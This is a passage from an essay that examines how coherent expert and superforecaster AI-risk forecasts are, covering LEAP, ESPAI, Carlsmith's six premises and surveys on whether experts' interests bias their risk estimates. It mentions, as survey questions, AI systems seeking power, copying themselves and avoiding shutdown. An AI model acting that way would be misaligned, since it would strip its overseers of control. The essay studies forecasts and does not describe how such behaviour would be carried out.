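The follow-up added the examples and also replaced percentages with odds. The switch to odds might account for a little of the drop. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find "1 in 20" more alarming than "5%," so someone who wants to express mild concern might choose a smaller probability when answering in odds. The examples probably mattered more, since most people don't know how small a small risk should be, and the lightning example gives them something to compare it with. Percentages can also skew answers, because they encourage people to use whole numbers, and the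 smallest one above zero is 1%.

It is unclear how much examples of small risks would change AI experts' estimates. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect on the public had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Grace and colleagues add that ESPAI respondents who had thought more about the social effects of very capable machines gave a higher median probability of extinction (9%) than those who had thought little (5%). They infer that more examples would be unlikely to lower their respondents' estimates radically. This is weak evidence, because people who are already worried about AI may spend more time thinking about it. An effect much smaller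 than the one on the public would still matter. If the examples lowered experts' estimates by a factor of only 100, a median of 5% would become 0.05%.

An experiment could separate the effect of the answer format from the effect of examples by randomly assigning experts to answer in percentages or odds, with or without examples. Until someone runs it, small probabilities from surveys that use different formats are hard to compare.

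### A forecast of votes, published as a probability

In November 2025, a dispute over the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) showed that researchers can misread their own questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025), the panel's white paper, originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each of three scenarios, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The 23% was therefore the average forecast of the share of panelists who would choose "rapid".

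Yarrow Bouchard noticed the error, and titotal, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, worked out why it matters. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert thinks 85% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% will choose it if not. The expected share is then

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 19.6% + 15.4% = 35%.

An expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should therefore answer 35%. Under the same assumptions, an expert who answers 23% would have to give rapid progress only about a 5% chance, since 0.05 × 85% + 0.95 × 20% is roughly 23%. The published number could reflect very different beliefs, depending on how much the experts trusted the panel's judgment.

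The best answer also depends on how the organizers score it. LEAP uses squared error, so the expert should forecast the average, which is 35% in this example. Under absolute error, the expert should answer 20%, the share that will choose "rapid" in the more likely case.

titotal doubts that many panelists did such calculations. The question ran to three and a half pages, most of which described the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it. Some panelists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, while others forecast the vote. Nobody can now tell which answers are which. LEAP's researchers had already dropped a question about students' use of AI because so many people misunderstood it.

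Bouchard also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the "slow" one had robots making coffee and unloading dishwashers in some homes by 2030. Panelists who expected less had no slower option, and the ambitious descriptions may have raised their expectations.

According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the researchers corrected the text to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists" will choose the rapid scenario. They defended asking about the panel's votes because the organizers can count those votes and score the forecasts, even if people in 2030 disagree about whether progress was rapid. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that the question gets useful information even from an expert who would choose "rapid" whatever happened. Karger also pointed out that the report's main findings rest on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that the error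 doesn't undermine the report as a whole.

Both sides' aims are compatible. titotal suggests asking panelists for their own probability of each scenario, the chance that each will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that will recognize a scenario if it happens. The organizers could then score the forecasts of votes and learn what the experts believe. The answers would also be linked, so if the survey asked for the overall share as well, analysts could compare it with the share implied by the other answers. Large gaps would identify people who had misread the question.

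LEAP still uses votes to define some outcomes, including the arrival of AGI. In April and May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts' median answers were an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 as the year of agreement if that happens. HLMI and AGI have different definitions, and the 2050 date assumes that the panel will agree this century, so comparing it with ESPAI's 2047 doesn't show whether experts have become more cautious since 2023. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 0.8 × 50% = 40%.

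Asking the same question again gives a better idea of how views have changed. LEAP panelists forecast AI's impact by 2040 in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, on a scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

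## Checks on one person's linked AI forecasts

The gaps between answers to ESPAI's differently worded questions reveal incoherence in the group but don't show whose answers conflict. To find out, researchers need several linked forecasts from the same person. A few projects have collected them, mostly to clean up their data or to understand a disagreement.

### Seven checks on economic forecasts

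Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Participants forecast outcomes such as GDP growth and unemployment for 2030 and 2050. For each outcome they gave an unconditional forecast and three conditional ones, which assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. They also gave a probability for each scenario. (The instructions told them to allow for disagreement among experts, so these probabilities may share some of the ambiguity of LEAP's scenario question.)

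The checks used each participant's median forecast, the value that the participant thought the outcome was equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Seven kinds of answer raised a flag:

| Check | Answers that raised a flag | Strict for medians? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | The unconditional forecast differs from the average of the conditional ones, weighted by the scenario probabilities, by more than five times its own size | No |
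| Range | The unconditional forecast is lower or higher than all three conditional ones | Yes |
| Order | The forecast for moderate progress is not between those for slow and rapid progress | No |
| Majority | AI progress moves the outcome in the opposite direction from the one that more than 85% of participants expect | No |
| Two dates | AI progress moves the outcome one way in 2030 and the other way in 2050 | No |
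| Plausible size | The forecast is outside set limits, such as −2% to 30% for yearly GDP growth | No |
| Jobs total | Unemployment and the shares of white-collar, blue-collar and service jobs add up to more than 100% | No |

The range check follows strictly from the definition of a median. Suppose a participant's median forecasts for growth are 2%, 2.5% and 4% in the three scenarios. Growth then has at least a 50% chance of being 4% or less in every scenario, and therefore overall, so the unconditional median can't be higher than 4%. By the same argument, it can't be lower than 2%. This holds whatever the probabilities of the scenarios, as long as one of the three must come true. A participant who expected even less progress than the "slow" scenario describes might reject that assumption.

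A coherent forecaster's overall median can differ from the weighted average of their medians for each scenario, because the law of total probability doesn't apply to medians. Karger and colleagues describe an imaginary forecaster who gives rapid progress a 40% chance, with median growth of about 8%, and slower progress a 60% chance, with median growth of about 2%. The weighted average is 4.4%. But if the forecasts within each scenario follow the bell curves in the example, the overall median is only about 2.6%, because most of the probability is on low growth. Subtracting 4.4 from 2.6 gives a signed gap of −1.8 points, even though the forecaster is coherent. Asking for means instead of medians would avoid this problem.

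This check was also very lenient. A growth forecast of 2.5% would raise a flag only if the other answers implied growth above 15% or below −10%. A forecast that 61% of adults will be in the labor force could never raise one, because the other answers would have to imply a share above 366% or below zero.

A person's median forecasts for the shares of the three kinds of job don't have to add up to 100% either. For example, someone might think there are three possible futures, all equally likely. In each, a different kind of job disappears and the other two make up half of the workforce each. The shares add up to 100% in every future, but each kind of job has a median share of 50%, so the medians add up to 150%.

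The remaining checks flag answers that break an expected link or look like typing errors. A flagged answer can still be coherent, since someone might think that AI will create jobs until 2030 and destroy them by 2050. The majority check flags people for holding an unusual view, so excluding them would have removed dissent rather than incoherence. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that many reasonable forecasts could raise a flag, and they used most flags only to ask participants whether they had meant their answers.

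### What happened to the flagged answers

Karger's team emailed the economists, AI experts and superforecasters whose answers the check had flagged. The team explained the check, listed the flagged answers and invited corrections, but told participants to leave any answer unchanged if it reflected what they believed. Those who spent substantial time on the review received another $50. The team didn't contact the public, although the public's forecasts contained several of the same inconsistencies.

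After the revisions, the team excluded forecasts only if they still failed the range check. It applied this rule separately to each outcome and each year, so a participant who failed on GDP could still count on unemployment. These are the numbers of people in the GDP results before and after the process:

| Group | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 64 | 7% |
| AI experts | 52 | 47 | 10% |
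| Superforecasters | 38 | 35 | 8% |
| General public | 401 | 261 | 35% |

The experts had a chance to correct their mistakes first, so the public's much larger reduction doesn't measure how much more coherent the experts were. The table includes only people with usable forecasts for both years.

The groups' median forecasts barely changed. Economists still expected GDP growth of 2.5% in both periods, and their forecast for 2030 under rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%. No group's median GDP forecast changed by more than half a percentage point, even though the public group had lost more than a third of its members. The AI experts' forecast for labor force participation in 2050 under rapid progress fell from 55% to 54%.

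This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who only needs a group's median. But it doesn't show that individuals' errors were small, because a median ignores how far each answer is from the middle, and errors in opposite directions cancel out.

The conditional forecasts also show that many participants had a consistent picture of the future. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 was 46.6% among economists who expected growth of at least 5% by 2030, and 58% among the other economists. Higher growth and lower participation fit together if machines produce the growth by taking over people's work, though a forecaster could coherently expect one without the other.

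### Carlsmith's six premises

Some AI risk estimates come from multiplying the probabilities of several premises. In 2021 Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, divided the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six premises about AI systems that have advanced skills, make plans and understand their situation. Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true. Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities gave a risk of about 5% by 2070. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the argument, notes that a year later Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%.

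Good Judgment, a company that provides forecasts by superforecasters, later asked some of them to rate the premises and the conclusion. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the medians of their final answers from May 2023.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
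| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% |
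| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters found the early premises more likely than Carlsmith did and the later ones much less likely. Their overall estimate of 1% in the second round is about five times the product of their medians for the premises. But group medians can conflict even if every member's forecasts are coherent. In the first round, when 21 superforecasters worked alone, the median overall estimate was instead lower than the product of the medians for the six premises (0.3% compared with 0.9%).

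The individual answers from the first round, which Carlsmith also published, are more useful. Seventeen people gave a single number for every question. For 13 of them, the overall estimate is equal or very close to the product of their six premises, so they probably just multiplied. Their answers are coherent, but they don't show what these people would have said if asked for the risk first. The other four gave these answers:

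| Superforecaster | Product of premises | Overall estimate | Signed gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% | +5.0 |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% | +14.6 |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% | +2.2 |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% | −4.0 |

Two of the three positive gaps may come from a misread question. Expert 4 gave 5% both overall and for the premise about humanity losing power, and expert 9 gave 15% for both. For that premise, they may have given the total chance of humanity losing power instead of the chance assuming the earlier premises were true. Multiplying their answers by the probabilities of the earlier premises would then count their doubts about those premises twice.

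A positive gap can also be coherent if the person counts catastrophes that don't follow Carlsmith's six steps. A negative gap is incoherent because the catastrophe happens whenever all six premises are true. Non-expert 6's estimate of 12% is therefore too low to be consistent with their other answers, although a four-point difference could easily be an arithmetic slip.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the experts who had reviewed Carlsmith's report earlier, had a larger gap. The probabilities he gave the premises multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He distrusted long chains of premises, so the difference may have been deliberate.

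The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, half of the 80% they gave to the systems in Carlsmith's first premise. Carlsmith points out that the two definitions differ, so the answers are technically compatible, but doubts that the difference justifies so large a gap. They also gave a 6% chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4%, more than the 1% overall estimate, but the two are compatible because the 6% also covers catastrophes in the 130 years after 2070.

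### The trouble with long chains

Small errors in a chain of premises compound. If someone gives 80% to each of five steps, the result is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. Lowering each estimate by ten percentage points, to 70%, roughly halves the result to 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17.

The errors may also tend to go in the same direction. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* criticizes the practice of listing the stages leading to an outcome, giving each a probability and multiplying them into a small number. In its example, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance. Together these imply a chance of less than 2%, and Trump won. A single upset can't prove that 2% was wrong, but there are reasons to suspect the method. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably strong, so the chance of passing the sixth should be above 50%, and people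 may forget to make that adjustment. People also hesitate to give probabilities close to 100%. Someone who never goes above 80% can't give a ten-stage outcome more than an 11% chance, however likely it is.

The effect depends on which outcome the chain leads to. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland argues that Carlsmith frames his argument around avoiding a catastrophe, when he could have asked how humanity might reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely. Suppose safety requires five things to go right, and a cautious forecaster gives each 80%. The chance of safety is then 33% and the risk is 67%. If disaster instead requires five things to go wrong, and the forecaster gives each of those 80%, the risk is 33%.

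Carlsmith accepts this concern but argues, in a reply to comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that refusing to break up a claim can hide how many things have to be true at once. An appendix to the report therefore restates the argument with fewer premises and in both positive and negative forms. This is a reasonable check because an expert whose answer depends heavily on the number of steps doesn't have a settled view. The survey of superforecasters also asked them whether multiplying their probabilities had given a different result from a direct estimate, and in which direction.

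How a risk is split matters when using a signed gap to look for bias. Splitting it into alternative causes tends to make the implied estimate too high, as in Tversky and Koehler's experiment on causes of death, while splitting it into successive steps tends to make the estimate too low.

### What the ESPAI data allow

ESPAI respondents who divided 100% among the long-run outcomes of HLMI also answered one of the extinction questions, so the published data contain pairs of linked answers from the same people.

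The link between the two answers is close but not strict. The question about outcomes gives extinction as an example of an extremely bad one, so someone who expects HLMI to arrive should give "extremely bad" at least as high a probability as extinction. Suppose a respondent gives 5% to an extremely bad outcome and 20% to extinction. These answers could be consistent if the respondent doubts that HLMI will ever exist, because the outcomes question assumed that it would. But with a 50% chance of HLMI, futures without it would need a 35% risk of extinction from AI (0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 35% = 20%), which would make weaker AI far more dangerous than HLMI.

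The opposite answers, 20% for an extremely bad outcome and 5% for extinction, are coherent, because outcomes other than extinction, such as a permanent dictatorship, might be extremely bad. The check would therefore catch someone who exaggerated the extinction estimate or played down extremely bad outcomes in the other question, but it would miss someone who lowered the extinction estimate out of wishful thinking.

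No published analysis seems to compare these pairs person by person. The closest result from Grace and colleagues compares answers within the outcomes question. Of all respondents, 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. These answers aren't contradictory, and they suggest that many respondents didn't let one overall feeling about AI decide every answer, although 5% is a small concession for an enthusiast.

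A future analysis could use the random assignment of extinction questions to estimate how much of the conflict comes from wording. If respondents who saw the question about failed control contradict their other answer more often than those who saw the general question, the extra contradictions can't be due to differences in motive between the groups.

### Skeptics and worriers predict their own changes of mind

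Linked forecasts can also show whether people's expectations about changing their minds are coherent. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. The participants read, argued and made forecasts over eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

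By the end, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% among the skeptics and fallen from 25% to 20% among the concerned. Little of this small convergence came from the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to recent AI progress.

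The organizers looked for "cruxes", questions with answers due by about 2030 that would change people's estimates the most. For each one, participants gave three forecasts: the chance of catastrophe, the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was yes. These determine the chance of catastrophe if the answer is no. In one of the report's examples, a concerned participant starts with a 25% chance of catastrophe and considers a question with a 20% chance of a yes. The participant's forecast would fall to 6.2% after a yes and rise to 29.7% after a no. The weighted average is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%, which equals the starting forecast, as coherence over time requires.

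If someone's answers implied a negative probability for the case where the linked question was answered no, the organizers asked them to revise. They dropped six of the 647 sets of forecasts because the participant declined or the new answers were still incoherent. They dropped seven more that implied a probability of exactly zero or 100%, which was possible but looked like a mistake. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the problems to "a few honest mistakes" by people who knew what they were doing.

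The low rate is encouraging but partly reflects an easy test. A person who picked all three numbers at random between 0% and 100% would pass half the time. The test is harder for skeptics, because someone who puts the total risk at 0.1% and the chance of a yes at 20% can't put the risk after a yes above 0.5%.

The most useful question for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. Learning the answer would be expected to reduce the typical pair's gap in risk estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

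A yes would push the groups further apart, raising the concerned group's median from 22.9% to 30.5% and the skeptics' from 0.1% to only 0.25%. A no would narrow the gap, because someone with the concerned group's median answers would fall to about 20.4% after years without evidence of these abilities. Weighted by this person's own probabilities of a yes and a no, the two possible forecasts still average 22.9%. The calculation gives an expected narrowing because it combines both people's probabilities of a yes, and the skeptics consider a yes very unlikely.

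Both groups' forecasts were nearly always coherent, even though disagreement this stubborn may look irrational. The forecasts also predicted little convergence by 2030. The groups were less divided about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a collapse in human well-being. The skeptics gave these a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group gave 40%.

One skeptic did discover an incoherent belief about the future. The participant had put the risk at 0.000001%, then guessed on a call that there was a 50% chance of changing this forecast within seven years, almost certainly upward. These beliefs conflict because a forecast so close to zero has almost no room to fall, so a possible decrease can't balance the expected increase. "Maybe that means my forecast is too low," the participant concluded, and raised it tenfold. The final figure was 0.0001%.

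Another skeptic directly estimated the risk at 0.2%, but got about a hundredth of that when they worked through Carlsmith's premises. They then cut the direct estimate only to 0.1%, explaining that they had been "hedging up" because the events were so far away and they disliked forecasting zero. The signed gap remained positive, but their explanation has nothing to do with wanting the risk to be high.

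The project also shows that an expert's view of AI's benefits does little to constrain their view of its risks. One question asked whether the world economy would grow by at least 15% in a single year by 2070, not counting production by AI outside human control. Ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. One concerned participant put the risk at 60% with the growth and 13.9% without it, reasoning that the AI systems behind it would also be powerful enough to be dangerous. Another put the risk at 1% with the growth and 19.8% without it, because growth under human control would show that people had learned to control AI. Both positions are coherent, so neither is a sign of wishful thinking.

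### When a whole panel moves upward

When LEAP repeated its question about AI's importance by 2040, the average forecast rose by 0.20 levels for experts, 0.39 for superforecasters and 0.07 for the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

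Two groups of skilled forecasters can both shift upward and still be coherent. A coherent forecaster can't expect, before seeing the news, to move upward on average, but the news itself can still raise their forecast. In the earlier example of two coin tosses, everyone watching moves from 25% to 50% if the first toss is heads, and all of them are coherent. A thousand observers would provide no more evidence of incoherence than one, because they saw the same toss.

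LEAP's panelists also saw much of the same news. When the spring survey began, the best AI system had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of more than three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. News of gains in AI capabilities can reasonably raise almost everyone's forecast at once.

For evidence of incoherence, researchers would need repeated shifts in the same direction, preferably on questions that depend on different news. LEAP's scale suits this because panelists give a probability for each level, which researchers can follow from one survey to the next. There have been only two surveys so far, so the shift could simply mean that AI had become more impressive than the panelists expected.

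Forecasts that look inconsistent can be compatible, as the panel's answers about AGI show. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree this century that AGI exists. If they do, experts give a 25% chance that they will agree by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The experts' median date is 2050, and the superforecasters' is 2047. An expert who gave the median answers would therefore put the chance of agreement by 2039 at 0.8 × 25% = 20%. In the same survey, experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI's importance by 2040 would be at least comparable to that of agriculture. These answers are compatible because AI could transform society without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI, or before most of the panel agrees that it has. They also mix medians with an average, so they may not describe any actual panelist.

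### No link to motives so far

No study appears to have connected inconsistencies between one person's linked AI forecasts to that person's motives. Karger and colleagues wanted usable economic forecasts, so they invited experts to remove any inconsistencies. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that motivated reasoning could be one reason their participants converged so little, but they didn't compare participants with different stakes or measure what anyone wanted to be true. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves the role of motivated reasoning as an open question in its summary of the project.

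The data from Karger and colleagues come closest to what such a test needs. They contain linked forecasts from before the revisions, along with answers from people who work at AI companies and people who don't. But only 27 participants worked in the AI industry, too few to detect a small bias.

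## Whether AI experts' risk judgments follow their interests

A simpler way to look for motivated reasoning is to check whether experts who stand to gain from different answers give different estimates of the risk.

If interests influence experts' judgments of AI risk, experts with the same knowledge should differ in predictable ways. An engineer at an AI company should see less danger than an equally well-informed engineer at a university. People who have spent decades building AI should be more reluctant than newcomers to call it dangerous. Experts who have defended a view in public should be slower to give it up. Those who hope for AGI soon should think it easier to control than other experts do.

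The hard part of testing whether interests shape experts' risk estimates is controlling for what the experts know. Company engineers have used systems that outsiders have never seen, and safety researchers have read more about how people might lose control of AI, so the two groups' estimates could differ because of their evidence rather than their interests.

### Accusations in both directions

Critics of AI companies say that developers play down the danger because high estimates would frighten customers and invite regulation, while critics of AI safety research say that safety researchers exaggerate the danger because their funding and status depend on it. The second accusation predates modern AI. Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, proposed that some elite groups' growing concern about new technologies was partly a stand-in for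 ideological criticism of American society.

Many AI researchers instead attribute concern about AI risk to misunderstanding. When Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% of respondents answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent".

Critics can accuse both developers and safety researchers of self-interest whether their risk estimates are high or low, so the accusation doesn't explain why they gave one estimate rather than another. If a developer puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% instead of 1%, a critic can say that the developer is advertising how powerful the product is, or wants rules that only large companies can afford to follow. If a safety researcher gives 1%, the critic can say that the researcher is boasting of success.

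Before using a developer's risk estimate to judge whether the developer is self-interested, a critic has to say which estimates self-interest makes more likely. Suppose the critic thinks that half of all developers are self-interested, and that 80% of self-interested developers would put the risk below 5%, compared with 50% of disinterested ones. An estimate below 5% then raises the probability that a developer is self-interested from 50% to 62%, while an estimate of 5% or more lowers it to 29%. A critic who won't lower the probability after a high estimate hasn't made a prediction that the estimate can test.

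### Nuclear scientists and toxicologists

Researchers have studied employers' influence on risk judgments for longer in other fields. Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear energy and nuclear waste for *Politics and scientific expertise* (1993). Scientists at universities and in state and local governments tended to see greater risks than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organizations or for private research laboratories. Life scientists were also more worried than physicists, chemists and engineers, but the differences between employers remained after Barke and Jenkins-Smith controlled for field of research.

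That rules out the simplest explanation based on knowledge, that biologists work at universities and physicists at laboratories, but not differences in knowledge within a field. A chemist who handles nuclear waste every day knows things that a university chemist doesn't. The more worried scientists aren't a neutral baseline either. A state government may have its own reasons to see nuclear waste as dangerous if the federal government wants to bury it there.

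*Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarizes a 1992 study in which Nancy Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed 170 members of the Society of Toxicology. Those who worked in industry saw chemicals as more benign than their colleagues in universities and government did. They also had somewhat more confidence that animal tests predict effects on human health. But when asked about a test that had found evidence of cancer, the industry toxicologists tended to have less confidence than the others that the result applied to people.

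This reversal is better evidence of motive than a difference in risk ratings alone, because someone who trusts animal tests more in general should still do so when the result is bad news. But Tappin and colleagues' objection still applies, since industry toxicologists may have good reasons to find a cancer result surprising.

A Canadian replication, *Intuitive Toxicology II*, linked toxicologists' technical judgments to their gender and worldview as well as their affiliation. Some of the apparent effect of employers may therefore come from the kinds of people they employ. Slovic later argued in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that values influence scientists' views of risk most at the limits of their expertise. Neil and colleagues similarly call affiliation bias "a natural outgrowth of the scientific ambiguity", since the toxicologists disagreed sharply about whether animal tests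 predict human health effects. AI experts have even less evidence when they judge whether people will control systems that don't exist yet, so interests could influence their judgments more than toxicologists'.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited. Most invitees had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI and said how well they knew certain technical terms. They also said when people should build AGI, which Field defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

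Field found two clusters of beliefs. In the first, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool", people who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that others overstate catastrophic risks and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". In the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people who expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

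These clusters group beliefs rather than people, and a smooth range of opinion from relaxed to worried would produce the same correlations. Many of the links may also be weak, because Field counted any statistically significant correlation of at least 0.25 as a link. At that level, one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

The table shows average agreement by occupation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

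| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers differed from the other two groups, but industry respondents answered much like academics. Industry respondents were slightly more inclined to call the risks overstated, but slightly less inclined to trust that an off switch would work. They were also the least inclined of the three groups to call safety work a waste of time. If profit simply made people complacent, we would expect the opposite on the last two statements.

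The samples are too small to settle much. Field's percentages are consistent with 57 academics, 14 people in industry, eight safety researchers and seven others. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people. Most of the safety researchers came from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the study. On the off switch, the gap of 1.64 points between academics and safety researchers is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The gap of 0.22 points between academics and industry is about half its standard error.

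Field prefers to explain experts' views on AI risk by what they know rather than by their interests. Respondents were less likely to agree that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI if they knew the term "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the rest. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It is the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew less about it were more likely to see future AI as a tool. Field suggests that skeptics may not know the arguments for AI risk, rather than reject them.

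That could be right, but concern may also come before familiarity with safety concepts. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about ways of supervising it, and safety researchers learn the vocabulary as part of their job. The correlations are also modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks.

In a small experiment within Field's survey, respondents read one of four randomly assigned articles. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. Respondents' views changed little, and Field could not show that any article had an effect. The warnings might have changed views more if ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of skepticism. But the excerpts took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people continued past them, or about 22 per article.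 Rosenberg and colleagues' project provides stronger evidence that ignorance is not the whole explanation, because its skeptics hardly changed their views after a median of 80 hours' work.

### Hoping for AGI and trusting the off switch

Field also compared respondents by when, if ever, they wanted people to build AGI. Those who wanted it soon rated the statement about turning off AIs 3.4 on average, while those who wanted people never to build it rated it 1.8. Motivated reasoning about controllability would produce this pattern, because someone eager for AGI would like to believe that people can switch it off.

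But the influence could easily run the other way, from people's risk judgments to their views on when to build AI. The question was what people *should* do, and a sensible answer depends on the risk. An unbiased person could reasonably want AI soon because they think it is easy to switch off, or want it never built because they think it is impossible to control.

The same difficulty affects one of ESPAI's questions. Grace and colleagues asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. Respondents may have chosen a speed because of their risk estimates, so it would be a mistake to treat their answers as wishes that explain those estimates.

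A better measure would cover hopes that don't depend on the risk. Researchers could ask experts how disappointed they would be if someone proved AGI impossible, or how much of their savings is in AI companies. These answers might still reflect beliefs about risk, but less directly.

### Comparing academics with industry researchers

ESPAI had far more respondents than Field's survey. Grace and colleagues found that researchers in academia and in industry both gave a median of 5% for AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, and the same median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) having extremely bad long-run effects. People in industry were a little more hopeful about the benefits. Their median was 12.75% for extremely good outcomes, compared with 10% in academia, and 30% for outcomes that were good on balance, compared with 25%.

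Two groups can have the same median but different opinions, especially when many people choose round numbers. Suppose 40% of each group answers exactly 5%. In the first group, 45% answer less and 15% answer more, and in the second those shares are reversed. Both medians are 5%, although the second group is much more worried. Comparing the full distributions, or the averages, would be more likely to reveal an effect of employment.

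Grace and colleagues also estimated, from public information on samples of respondents and non-respondents, that industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. If those most loyal to their companies stayed away, the survey would understate the difference. "Industry" covers many jobs, and a researcher who improves a retailer's recommendations has much less at stake in forecasts about HLMI than an employee of a company trying to build it.

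The evidence on whether career stake affects risk judgments is mixed. Of all respondents, 57.8% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The share was 48.0% among those who had spent at least 20 years in their field. This might be because people with more invested in AI are less willing to see it as dangerous, or because long-serving researchers remember earlier predictions about AI that failed. Researchers with more than 10,000 citations presumably also have a great deal invested in the field, but their share was 56.3%, close to the overall figure.

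Some differences have no obvious connection to interests. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others and gave a median of 10% for extinction, compared with 5% among those from Europe and North America. Region makes at least as much difference to these medians as working in industry does, so a comparison of employers that ignored region could mistake a regional difference for one between employers.

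People who had thought more about AI's social effects gave a higher median risk of extinction, but the paper's more striking figures are unreliable. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot about these effects gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. In another, the median for people who had thought more is 5%. These figures can't both be true of the same group, because if 71% answered above 10%, the median must also be above 10%. The individual answers are public, so another researcher could find the error.

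### What the LEAP panel shows

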